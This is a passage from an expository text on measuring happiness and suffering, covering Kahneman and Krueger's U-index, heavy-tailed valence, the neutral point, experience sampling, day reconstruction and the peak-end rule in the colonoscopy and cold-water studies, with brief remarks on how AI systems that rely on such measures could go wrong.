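Kahneman and Krueger proposed the *U-index* (U for "unpleasant" or "undesirable"), which avoids most of these problems by ignoring how strong feelings are. It is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. An episode counts as unpleasant if the highest rating given to any unpleasant feeling is strictly greater than the highest given to any pleasant feeling.

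The U-index does not depend on whether Tim uses only the numbers from 2 to 4 while Jim uses the whole range, because the same feeling remains strongest under any rule that converts one person's numbers into another's while keeping them in order. The U-index is also a proportion of time, so a researcher can say that one group's is 20% lower than another's. Kahneman and Krueger point out that this kind of comparison is not possible with net affect. For the day with the headache, the U-index is one hour in sixteen, or 6.25%, under every assumption considered so far.

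| Version of the day | Balance | U-index |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings taken at face value | +13 | 6.25% |
| Pain counts three times its rating | −3 | 6.25% |
| Neutral point one point higher | −3 | 6.25% |
| Headache at −1 instead of −8 | +20 | 6.25% |

The last row shows a drawback of the U-index, which stays the same even when almost all of the pain is relieved. Suppose a treatment reduced the headache to −1 but made it last two hours instead of one, and the second hour would otherwise have been at +1. The balance would rise from 13 to 18, but the U-index would double to 12.5%, so a system that minimised the index would withhold the treatment.

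Kahneman and Krueger acknowledge the loss and compare the U-index to the poverty rate, which measures how many people are below a line but not how far below. The index also omits differences among pleasant experiences. In the Texas survey, prayer and worship ranked joint seventh of nineteen activities by net affect but ninth by U-index, because some women reported very strong positive feelings during prayer, which the index does not measure.

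The two measures ranked most activities similarly. The morning commute came last on both, and women's strongest feeling during it was unpleasant about 29% of the time. The average woman spent 17.7% of her day in an unpleasant state, and the 10% of women who spent the most time in one accounted for 38% of the total. Such figures can help in deciding whom to help and which activities to change, but they do not measure how bad the unpleasant time was.

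The index still depends on comparing the strength of pleasant and unpleasant feelings within an episode. It is unaffected by differences in how people use the rating scale only if each person uses the numbers the same way for both kinds of feeling. If the woman with the headache rated happiness generously and worry sparingly, worry might really be the stronger feeling in an hour she rated 3 for happiness and 2 for worry. If that were true of all twelve of her mildly pleasant hours, her U-index would be 13 hours in 16, or about 81%. The index also depends on which feelings people are asked to rate. Adding another unpleasant feeling to the list can raise the index but never lower it, and Kahneman and Krueger note that there is no formal process for choosing the list.

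### A long tail of extreme feeling

The U-index loses more information when the worst experiences are much worse than mild ones. A scale from 0 to 10 suggests that the most intense pain is about ten times as strong as a pain rated 1. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) argues that the true range of both pleasure and pain is at least a hundredfold, and that extreme experiences are common enough to matter for policy. On this view, the top few points of a rating scale cover a very wide range of intensities.

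Some specialised pain scales are built on the same idea. The instructions for the KIP scale, which people with cluster headaches use, state that a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings on himself, suggested that each step on his scale equalled ten of the step below. If the KIP rule held from 1 upwards for both pleasure and pain, the hour at −8 would be about 25 times as intense as an hour at +1, and an hour at +3 about 2.5 times. The day's balance would then be 12 + 7.5 − 25.1, or about −5.6.

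Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tested their claim in a 2019 online pilot survey with 97 usable responses. Participants described their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences and rated each on a slider from 0 to 10. They then stated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The median answer was twice as intense, for both pain and pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy thought it plausible that at least six to seven such doublings separate the mildest experiences from the most extreme, which would make the most extreme at least about a hundred times as intense as the mildest.

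That extrapolation is weak, because a worst pain of 10 and a second worst of 5 also differ by a factor of two, and both fit on an ordinary scale. A more telling result is that people's slider scores did not match their descriptions. Among those whose answers were clear enough to compare, 86% described a larger ratio between their two worst pains than their slider scores implied, and 88% did so for their two greatest pleasures. Either the top of the slider compresses intensity or people exaggerate when they describe such differences. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that future versions include questions to detect a tendency to exaggerate.

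They also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. Experiences drawn from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, matched the pattern of answers better than normally distributed ones. But they rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the match is in the shape of the pattern, not the size of the range.

A critic might object that the hypothesis is only about labels, since anyone can divide the same range of feeling into ten units or a thousand. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply with a thought experiment in which a person starts in a neutral state, pain is added in tiny amounts, and each difference the person notices counts as one step. If the hypothesis is true, the count will be far higher than if it is false by the time the person passes out or stops noticing any change. These steps are close to the units Edgeworth proposed, so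 they avoid arbitrary labels, but the count supports a claim about *intensity* only if every noticeable step is equally large.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's answer to another objection casts doubt on that condition. The objection is that the response to pain might flatten as pain increases, just as the ear becomes less sensitive as sounds get louder. They suggest that people may notice a worsening only when pain increases by a constant percentage, and that smaller increases still hurt. In that case, a noticeable step is larger in severe pain than in mild pain, so counting steps would understate the range they want to measure.

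Evolution also gives a reason to expect a narrower range. If intense feelings use energy, natural selection should make them only as strong as they need to be to change behaviour. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond that the system may need room for many separate causes of pleasure or pain to add up, even though everyday feelings stay moderate because these causes rarely coincide. This is possible, but it does not show that the range spans a factor of a hundred. Hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a usual level of happiness after major events, is a weaker objection to a wide range because it concerns how long a feeling lasts, not how strong it can be at its peak.

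Newer evidence suggests that people use the ordinary part of rating scales fairly evenly. Experiments in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) on how people interpret response scales found only mild departures from equal steps. The paper scores these departures from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that scales may be roughly even up to about 8 and compressed above that. They advise analysts to test the case where the last two points cover as much feeling as the first eight, which would score 0.25 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe extreme non-linearity as rare, but this is compatible with the proposal if the compression affects only feelings that few respondents have in mind when they fill in a survey.

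Even mild unevenness matters for a net figure. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates under different spacings of the scale. Effects mostly kept the same direction, but the relative size of two effects, such as those of unemployment and income, often changed a lot. A hedonic balance depends on relative sizes because it weighs a large pain against many small pleasures. The kink would not change the headache at −8, but it would make a headache at −10 count as 16 points instead of 10, reducing that day's balance from +11 to +5.

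### When the position of zero matters

Many decisions do not need a zero at all. Let S be the sum of everyone's ratings under some option, each multiplied by the hours it lasts, and let H be the total number of hours that people live through. If the neutral point is at z on the rating scale, the balance is

V = S − zH

The difference between options A and B is then

V(A) − V(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] − z × [H(A) − H(B)]

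When the options affect the same people for the same time, H(A) equals H(B) and z cancels out. Reducing the headache from −8 to −1 is worth 7 points whether neutral is 0, +1 or any other value. A system that helps someone plan a day of fixed length can therefore rank its suggestions without knowing whether the day as a whole is better than neutral. This also holds if people have different neutral points, provided that each person lives the same number of hours under both options.

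The cancellation fails if the system gives extra weight to pain, as the theorem on total utility allows, because the neutral point z then determines which hours get the extra weight. If pain counts three times as much as pleasure, raising an hour from +1 to +2 adds 1 point when z is 0. It adds 3 points when z is +2, because the hour then goes from mildly unpleasant to neutral.

Where zero is set always matters when an option changes how long people live or how many people exist, because H then differs between options. One more day like the one in the example is worth +13 if neutral is at 0 and −3 if neutral is at +1. For a new person, the calculation also assumes that never existing is equivalent to a neutral life, which is a separate ethical claim.

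The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* uses life satisfaction to show why the location of the zero point for well-being matters. One programme raises 100 people from 6 to 8 out of 10 for a year, which is worth 200 points wherever the zero point is. Another gives 100 people an extra year of life at 6, which is worth 100 × (6 − z) points, where z is the life satisfaction score at the zero point. That is 600 points if z is 0 and 100 points if z is 5. The two programmes are worth the same if z is 4.

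Both of those values for z are hard to accept. Putting zero at the bottom of the scale means that nobody can report a life that is bad overall, while putting it at 5 implies that a large share of the world's population would be better off not existing. The Happier Lives Institute also asked 128 people in Britain two questions about where zero lies. On average, they placed being "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 and being indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. The extra year is worth 70 points if zero is at 5.3, which is less than the other programme provides, and 470 points if zero is at 1.3, which is more.

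The sample was small, and the question was about satisfaction with life, so neither number can be taken as the neutral point for feelings. The two answers may differ because people have reasons for living that a satisfaction score omits, such as commitments to other people, or because they are reluctant to call any life worse than death. An AI that treated the midpoint of a scale as the level below which life is not worth living could conclude that a great many people have negative net well-being. A later section examines this scenario.

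## Recording feelings as they happen

Edgeworth's hedonimeter would record a person's feelings at every moment of their life. Researchers have come closest to it with *experience sampling*, in which people report how they feel at random moments of an ordinary day. The sampled moments represent the rest, much as a poll of a thousand voters represents an electorate.

### From a prompt to an average

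*Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* (Mill, Realo and Allik, 2016) reports a fairly typical study of 110 Estonians, half of them students and half aged 61 to 84. Software prompted each person to report their feelings seven times a day for 14 days, at random times during waking hours. Random timing prevents people from reporting only when they have time or something to tell. It also gives an activity that fills a quarter of the waking day about a quarter of the prompts, so a plain average of the answers weights each feeling by how long it lasts, as total utility requires.

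At each prompt, participants rated how well various emotions described their current state, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a large extent"). They answered 82.8% of the prompts, or about 81 of the 98 scheduled for each person. Happiness averaged 2.05, sadness 1.34, fear 1.12 and anger 1.11. Subtracting the mean of the three unpleasant emotions from happiness gives a hedonic balance of 0.86 (the maximum is 3).

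Other researchers word the question differently, which changes what they can calculate. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, asked "How do you feel right now?" and gave people a slider from "Very bad" to "Very good", so each answer combines pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015), in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, had people tick which of 18 emotions they were feeling. Their data show how often people feel joy or anger, but not how strongly, so researchers can't compute a hedonic balance from them.

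### Reconstructing the day before

Prompts interrupt people, and answering them for two weeks is demanding. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman and colleagues, 2004) introduced *day reconstruction* as an alternative and tried it on the 909 working women discussed earlier. Before rating any feelings, respondents divide the whole previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and note when each one ended. This should help them remember enough detail that their ratings depend less on general impressions.

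Episodes differ in length, so the analyst has to weight each rating by its duration. An hour rated 1 and four hours rated 5 average (1 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 4.2, whereas ignoring duration would give 3. Errors in the timing of episodes therefore distort the measure of well-being. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, found that the average length of episodes differed significantly between people who reconstructed a day and people who responded to prompts during it. They thought day reconstruction might be less accurate about time. But they had only 17 participants, split among three methods, so the two groups may have had different days.

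A better comparison uses both methods with the same people. In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) sent 90 Americans aged 50 or older six prompts a day for a week and had them reconstruct one of the days. The two methods gave almost the same group averages. On a scale from 0 to 100, average happiness was 66.2 by sampling and 66.8 by reconstruction, and average sadness was 12.6 and 14.0.

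The two methods agreed less well about individuals. The correlation between people's average scores on the two methods was 0.80 for happiness and 0.78 for sadness. Given how widely scores varied, a correlation of 0.80 implies that the difference between a person's two happiness scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The methods agreed no better when the comparison used only the prompts from the reconstructed day instead of the whole week. One possible cause of the disagreement is that Schneider and colleagues averaged the episodes without weighting them by length. The methods agreed even less about how much a person's feelings varied, with correlations of 0.54 for happiness and 0.47 for sadness.

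In *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, Lucas and colleagues used both methods to measure feelings at the same moments in two studies. The two methods agreed closely on how people feel on average in a given kind of situation, but agreement was quite low on how one person's feelings changed from moment to moment. They also found preliminary evidence that expectations about a situation influence reconstructed ratings more than sampled ones. Someone who believes that lunch with friends is fun may give yesterday's lunch a high rating even if they were bored. Day reconstruction can therefore help a statistician compare how people feel while commuting and while cooking, but it is a poor way for an assistant to find out whether its advice improved a particular lunch.

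In *Happiness fast and slow?*, Frijters (2024) criticises day reconstruction for predicting major life decisions badly. Several studies that used it found that unemployed people were as happy over the day as employed people, even though the unemployed are often desperate to find work and report much lower life satisfaction. The researchers who first reported this explained that unemployed people enjoy each activity less but spend less time on work, which most people find unpleasant. For example, if employed people spend eight hours working at +2 and eight hours on other things at +5, they average +3.5, the same as unemployed people who spend all sixteen hours at +3.5.

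A method that adds up feelings should give equal totals to days that feel equally good, so this result does not show that the measurement failed. But a system that relied only on these totals would have little reason to help an unemployed person find a job, which is a problem if the person's own judgement of their life should count.

### How often people feel good or bad

Trampe and colleagues collected 65,721 reports from 11,572 people, mostly in France, through a free smartphone app. Participants felt only positive emotions 41% of the time, only negative emotions 16%, and both at once 33%. They reported no emotion in the remaining 10%. Joy was the most common emotion, at 35% of the time, followed by love at 30% and anxiety at 29%.

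Trampe and colleagues summarise this as positive emotions occurring 2.5 times as often as negative ones. That ratio compares the 41% of the time when people felt only positive emotions with the 16% when they felt only negative ones. If mixed moments count on both sides, people felt something positive 74% of the time and something negative 49% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio also depends on which emotions are listed. Alertness, which people ticked 24% of the time, is counted as positive but is not obviously pleasant.

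A scale with a midpoint between negative and positive shows more clearly whether people's feelings are positive or negative overall. In *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (2026), 55 people answered five random prompts a day for a week on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The average was 3.41, a little above the midpoint of 3. Individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.35, so if they followed a bell curve, about one person in eight averaged below the midpoint for the week.

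Killingsworth's study is much larger, with 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed adults in the United States, or about 52 per person. Each doubling of income was associated with roughly the same improvement in average feelings, and the size of that improvement was almost identical above and below $80,000 a year. Income still explained less than 1% of the differences in how people felt.

Earlier research had found that feelings stopped improving once income reached about $75,000. Killingsworth suggests that the response scale could account for this. The earlier surveys used yes-or-no questions, and even in the poorest group, more than 70% of answers were already at the top, which left little room for richer people to score higher. In his study, only 5.5% of answers reached the top of the slider. An AI system that measured feelings with yes-or-no questions could likewise conclude that nothing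 more would help people who still had a lot to gain.

None of these samples represents a whole population. Most participants in the two large studies had sought out an app about happiness or emotions. Killingsworth wrote in 2021 that he knew of no experience sampling study with a representative sample. Such studies are still rare. *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) found six among 162 recent studies. The figures are good evidence that pleasant moments outnumber unpleasant ones for most people who answer such prompts, but weaker evidence about people who never download the app, perhaps because they are too ill or too unhappy.

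### Sampling error and rare extremes

Suppose a system sends someone 98 prompts over two weeks and the person answers 71% of them, the rate in Schneider and colleagues' study. That leaves 70 answers. If the answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points and are independent, the standard error of their average is

1.2 / √70 ≈ 0.14

The true average for those two weeks will usually lie within about 0.28 points of the estimate.

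Feelings persist, so a person's successive answers are not independent. Schneider and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41 between a person's happiness at one prompt and at the next, about two hours later. This correlation makes two weeks of answers a less precise guide to how the person *usually* feels, though the estimate for the two weeks themselves is still sound because the prompts are timed at random. If the person answers five prompts a day and successive answers are correlated in this way, 70 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard error of the estimate of how they usually feel rises to 0.20. It would be higher still if bad days tend to follow bad days.

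Detecting small improvements takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new routine raises someone's average by 0.2 points, a system would need about 565 independent answers under each of the old and new routines. Because successive answers are correlated, it would need to collect about 1,100 answers under each routine, which would take more than seven months per routine at five answers a day.

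These calculations work well for feelings that come and go every day, but they break down for rare extremes. Consider an agony that fills 0.1% of waking time, which could be a single attack of about ten minutes every ten days. The chance that all 70 answered prompts miss it is

0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 0.93

How much this matters depends on how bad the agony is. The next table is for a person whose other moments average +2. On an ordinary scale, the agony would be −10. The table also includes larger negative numbers because extreme feelings may be far more intense than rating scales suggest, as discussed in the previous section.

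| Level of the agony | True average | Estimate if every prompt misses it (93% of cases) | Estimate if one prompt catches it (6.5% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| −100 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| −1,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −12.31 |

If the agony counts as −10, it barely affects the average, so missing it causes little error. At −1,000, it halves the true average, and most samples give an estimate about a point too high, while the rest give one far too low. Below about −2,000, the true average is negative, but 93% of samples would still give an estimate of about +2.

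If every prompt misses the agony, the analyst cannot tell from the standard error, because it is calculated only from variation within the sample. The 70 answers still vary by only 1.2 points, so the analyst will still report an error of 0.14.

Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach (2022), in *Measuring affect dynamics*, offer a practical way to decide how many prompts a study needs. They took 7,016 people who had each reported their mood at least 50 times, drew random subsets of 3 to 30 reports, and compared each subset's average with the average of that person's full record. This is a sensible test for ordinary moods, but even the full record, at about 112 reports per person, has about an 89% chance of missing a state that occupies 0.1% of a person's time, so the benchmark usually misses such rare states, as the samples do.

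Sending one person more prompts is not realistic, because they would need to give about 3,000 answers, or seven a day for 14 months, to have a 95% chance of recording the agony at least once. Large groups are more promising. If such states filled 0.1% of time in Killingsworth's sample, about 1,700 of his reports would have come during one. That would be enough to estimate how common they are, if people answered during them. But the slider would still not distinguish agony from a very bad headache if people put both at the "Very bad" end.

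It is better to record extremes separately. Cobb and Gross note that random prompts are unlikely to catch events such as intense fear, and that asking people to report whenever a specified event occurs works better for rare events. An analyst could estimate ordinary hours from random prompts, have people log the length and severity of each attack of fear, and combine the two in proportion to time. The balance then depends on a few reports that people probably write after the attack has passed, which brings back some of the reliance on memory that sampling was supposed to remove.

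### Missing answers, late answers and the effect of asking

The typical study in the 2026 review lasted ten days and sent five prompts a day. The median response rate was 76.7%, and rates ranged from 21% to 97% across studies. At the median rate, a participant in a typical study would answer about 38 of the 50 prompts.

Missing answers shrink the sample and can also bias the average. If people feel d points worse at the moments they miss than at the moments they answer, and they miss 23.3% of prompts, the average is too high by 0.233 × d. A one-point difference produces an error of 0.23, which is larger than the standard error of 0.14, and sending more prompts does not reduce it.

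There are good reasons to expect that people feel different when they miss a prompt than when they answer one. Cobb and Gross report earlier researchers' warning that some situations make people less likely to respond to a signal, or unable to. For safety, Schneider and colleagues told participants to ignore prompts while driving and gave them eight minutes to respond, so their data will contain few reports of how people feel while driving. In the Texas survey, the morning commute was the least pleasant activity of the day, so missing these moments could make people seem happier than they are. Missed prompts could also make people seem less happy than they are, since they may ignore their phones when they are dancing or deep in conversation. A response rate alone does not show which effect is larger.

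Missed prompts probably make extreme feelings look rarer than they are. If people answered one prompt in five while in agony and the usual three in four otherwise, agony that filled 0.1% of their time would make up less than 0.03% of their answers. Excluding participants who answered too few prompts, as researchers did in nearly half of the studies that Peeters and colleagues reviewed, can make this worse. If distress makes people stop answering, these exclusions remove some of those whose lives are going worst.

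A less obvious problem is that some of these answers rely on memory. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, distinguish questions about the present moment from repeated questions that ask people to look back. Studies often mix the two. *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology* asked heart attack survivors about stressful events in the past hour, and had them rate their moods from "none of the time" to "all of the time", a scale that can only describe a period, not an instant. Even a question about the present can become a question about the past if the person answers late. Among studies with a fixed time limit for responding, the median limit was 30 minutes and the longest was eight hours. People have to remember a much shorter period than in a yearly survey, but a system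 that treats these answers as instant utility still mistakes recall for direct measurement.

Asking about feelings may also change them, and testing this requires randomising what people are asked. De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, assigned 90 people to report only positive emotions, negative emotions or non-emotional states for a week. With about 30 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups' averages would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of around 0.7 standard deviations. The design also cannot isolate the effect of the interruptions themselves, because all three groups were interrupted.

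The risk probably grows when people see their results. Trampe and colleagues' app sent users a weekly summary of their emotions. Leertouwer and colleagues describe clinical programmes that give people such summaries in order to change how they understand their experiences. If that works, an assistant that asks about someone's mood and discusses the answers is treating the person as well as measuring their mood, and its data cannot show how they would have felt without these conversations.

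Finally, experience sampling has no standard design. The studies in the 2026 review lasted from 4 to 90 days and sent from 2 to 21 prompts a day. In nearly two thirds of them, researchers wrote new questions, and only about a tenth of those studies reported evidence that the new questions measured what they were meant to. Only half published the full wording and scales of all their questions. Analysis varies too. Peeters and colleagues describe a project in which 12 research teams used the same experience sampling data to choose which symptoms a treatment should target, and no two teams chose the same set. Similarly, two AI systems that act on sampled feelings could make different recommendations from identical data because their developers had cleaned or modelled the answers differently.

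### Inferring mood without asking

Phones, watches, cameras and messages produce data all day without interrupting anyone. An AI system could use this data to estimate someone's mood minute by minute, even without the person's knowledge. A common way to build such a system is to collect sensor data and self-reports from the same people, then train a model to predict the reports. The model's estimates then have the same weaknesses as the reports. For example, if hardly anyone answers a prompt while in agony, the training data will contain very few examples of agony.

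Accuracy figures for these models mean little without a baseline. Participants in Trampe and colleagues' study felt at least one positive emotion 74% of the time, so a program that always predicted "some positive emotion" would be 74% accurate without detecting anything.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. In Schneider and colleagues' data, stable differences between people accounted for 63% of the variation in momentary happiness. A model that always predicted each person's usual level would therefore reach a correlation of √0.63, or about 0.79, without detecting any change in how a person felt. A system that has to choose between actions needs to detect those changes, so developers should test how well a model tracks changes within one person, using weeks of data that were not part of its training.

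Continuous sensing has an advantage for rare extremes because it covers the minutes between prompts, but it can produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector correctly flags 99% of minutes in agony and wrongly flags 1% of all other minutes. Over 100,000 waking minutes, or about 104 days, a person who is in agony 0.1% of the time spends 100 minutes in it. The detector flags 99 of them, but it also flags 999 minutes without agony, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false. If the system counted every flagged minute as agony, it would overstate the amount of agony about elevenfold.

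The same detector could still help decide when to ask people how they feel. It flags about 10 or 11 minutes a day, and asking a question each time would stay within the range that sampling studies already use. Peeters and colleagues mention such designs, in which an event of interest triggers a period of more frequent questions. Random prompts would have to continue as well, because answers collected only at flagged moments would make a person's life look worse than it is.

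Asking also gives people more control than sensing does. Users of Trampe and colleagues' app could postpone or reject any questionnaire, and they knew what they were disclosing when they answered. Someone whose mood a system infers from their typing or face may have no chance to refuse or to correct a mistake. A model that learned to associate slow typing with low mood may wrongly classify someone with a sprained wrist as depressed, and the system can't detect the error without an answer from that person.

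## What people remember of an experience

Anyone who wants to know how an experience felt usually asks afterward. Doctors ask patients about the past two weeks, and an AI assistant could ask each evening how its plan for the day worked out. The answers measure remembered utility. They would be an easy way to estimate total utility if people judged a past experience by adding up its moments, but experiments since the early 1990s suggest that people come closer to averaging a few of them.

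Most people accept, when someone spells it out, that the pain of each moment adds to the total, so nine painful injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the extra two. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, suspected that memory does not work this way. They contrasted a memory that works like a film, in which every scene takes up its proper time, with one that works like a few photographs, which people average without any record of how long the experience lasted.

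They called the expected result *duration neglect*, meaning that the length of an experience has little or no independent effect on how people later evaluate it. Length could still affect the evaluation indirectly, by changing how people feel during the experience, since a long one may become more boring or more painful as it goes on.

### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 people brief clips without a plot. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. The pleasant clips averaged 110.5 seconds in the long version and 36.5 seconds in the short one. Each person saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the other half.

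While they watched, participants moved a slider that turned on as many as seven green lights for pleasant feelings or seven red lights for unpleasant ones. A computer recorded the slider's position every second. After each clip, participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

The average of two readings, the most intense one and the last one, best predicted these overall ratings. According to Kahneman and colleagues, this average correlated at 0.77 with ratings of the pleasant clips and 0.69 with ratings of the unpleasant ones. This pattern is called the *peak-end rule*. With the peak-end average held constant, the correlation between duration and the overall rating was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised their average rating only from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference small enough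 to be due to chance.

A clip of a puppy playing with a flower shows how a longer pleasure can leave a slightly worse memory. Viewers of the 33-second version gave it an average reading of 1.72 at the end and an overall rating of 33.5. By the end of the 100-second version, the average reading had fallen to −0.18, just below neutral, and the overall rating was 30.4. Only 16 people saw each version, so the difference between the overall ratings may not be reliable.

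Participants might have taken "overall, how much pleasure" as a question about their strongest feeling. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore asked another 96 people to rank the clips for a videotape that future participants would watch. For the unpleasant clips, they told people to keep the tape's total unpleasantness as low as possible, which should have given them a reason to prefer short clips. Duration still had no noticeable effect on the rankings.

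An earlier experiment, which Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe, removed memory from the task. People read a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given at five-minute intervals, and judged how bad the whole episode was. They rated the series 2, 5, 8, 4 as less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort. The sum of the ratings rises from 15 to 19, but the peak-end average falls from 8 to 6. The participants could see every rating, so duration neglect can't be due only to forgetting.

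### Colonoscopies

The colonoscopy patients mentioned earlier were part of a larger study at a Toronto hospital. Other patients in the study reported their own discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The procedures averaged 23 minutes, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, so some lasted several times as long as others. Kahneman and colleagues report that the later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration.

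The physicians who carried out the procedures also neglected duration. When researchers asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers barely correlated with how long the procedure had taken (a correlation of 0.05).

These correlations suggest that a gentler ending would leave patients with a better memory of the procedure. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For 337 of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was mildly uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than the earlier part of the procedure. The other 345 had the usual procedure. Staff opened the envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they could not treat the groups differently before then. They never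 told patients which group they were in.

| Outcome | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in memory was modest but statistically clear, while the effect on behaviour is much less certain. The trial's main outcome was return visits over a median of 5.3 years, and the difference between 48% and 53% could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and whether it found anything abnormal. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%.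 A statistical procedure had picked those three factors because they predicted return visits in the same data, which makes the adjusted result weaker evidence than a clear difference in the raw rates.

Any benefit seems to have gone to patients who had few other reasons to come back. Among them, 43% of the extended group returned, compared with 32% of the usual group. Among patients with more reasons to return, the figures were 72% and 71%.

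The trial doesn't directly show that patients preferred more pain to less, because each patient had only one version of the procedure. The group averages don't show any extra pain either. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 99 for the usual procedure (3.7 × 26.8 minutes) and 97 for the extended one (3.5 × 27.6 minutes). A minute or two of mild discomfort is too small to detect among the ordinary differences between two groups of patients. Researchers had to give the same people two painful episodes to find out whether they would choose the longer one.

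### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students each complete two cold-water trials. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenter warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. Half of the students had the long trial first. Students reported their pain throughout on a meter from 0 to 14. Later, the experimenter told them they could choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

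Pain fell clearly during the last 30 seconds for 21 of the students, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. Suppose it stayed at 8.5 throughout the first minute and then fell at a constant rate. The average over the last 30 seconds is then (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, so the long trial adds 30 × 6.45 = 193.5 to the summed pain.

| Measure of pain | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all seconds | 60 × 8.5 = 510 | 510 + 193.5 ≈ 704 |
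| Average per second | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Peak-end average | (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and almost 40% more. Choosing it conflicts with the rule, derived earlier from the axioms of total utility, that adding an unpleasant period never makes an experience better. The choice fits the peak-end rule, and so do the differences between students. Of the 21 whose pain fell clearly as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, so the two trials had similar peak-end averages for them, and five chose the long trial.

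Continuous pain reporting, which might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, doesn't explain the preference for the long trial. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people and no meter, 24 still chose it. *Back to Bentham?* adds that the students weren't trying to prove their toughness, since all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could. Nor were they seeking the pleasure of relief, which was stronger after the short trial.

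Poor memory for time explains little of the students' choices. Seventeen students knew which trial was longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one. Students' beliefs about duration correlated only 0.16 with their choice, compared with 0.80 for which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable. One student compared the durations after choosing and muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

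Kahneman and colleagues called the preference a mistake. They did not believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. The 1997 paper mentions unpublished experiments that support this view. When people see descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always pick the short one, but when they judge them one at a time, most follow the peak-end rule. A person can therefore prefer the short trial when comparing descriptions but the long one when relying on memory. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* discusses the ethics of acting on the memory-based preference in medicine, and the same question arises for an AI that could make people remember experiences more favorably by managing how they end.

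The same result occurred in an experiment that used an unpleasant sound instead of cold water. People heard the sound for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer to hear the longer sound again, and this preference did not change over ten decisions.

### Why memory might leave duration out

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge an episode by constructing a representative moment, more like a collage than an exact memory of one instant. The worst and last moments contribute heavily to the collage. People may know how long the episode lasted, but they store this knowledge separately, and it does not affect how they feel about the collage unless something draws their attention to the duration.

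Such a memory could be useful without being accurate. Immediate pain makes an animal stop what it is doing, while remembered pain helps it avoid the same harm later. In a 1954 experiment that the 1997 paper cites, rats' fear after repeated electric shocks depended on the shocks' strength but not their duration. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so it would not necessarily produce memories that help an animal minimise its total pain.

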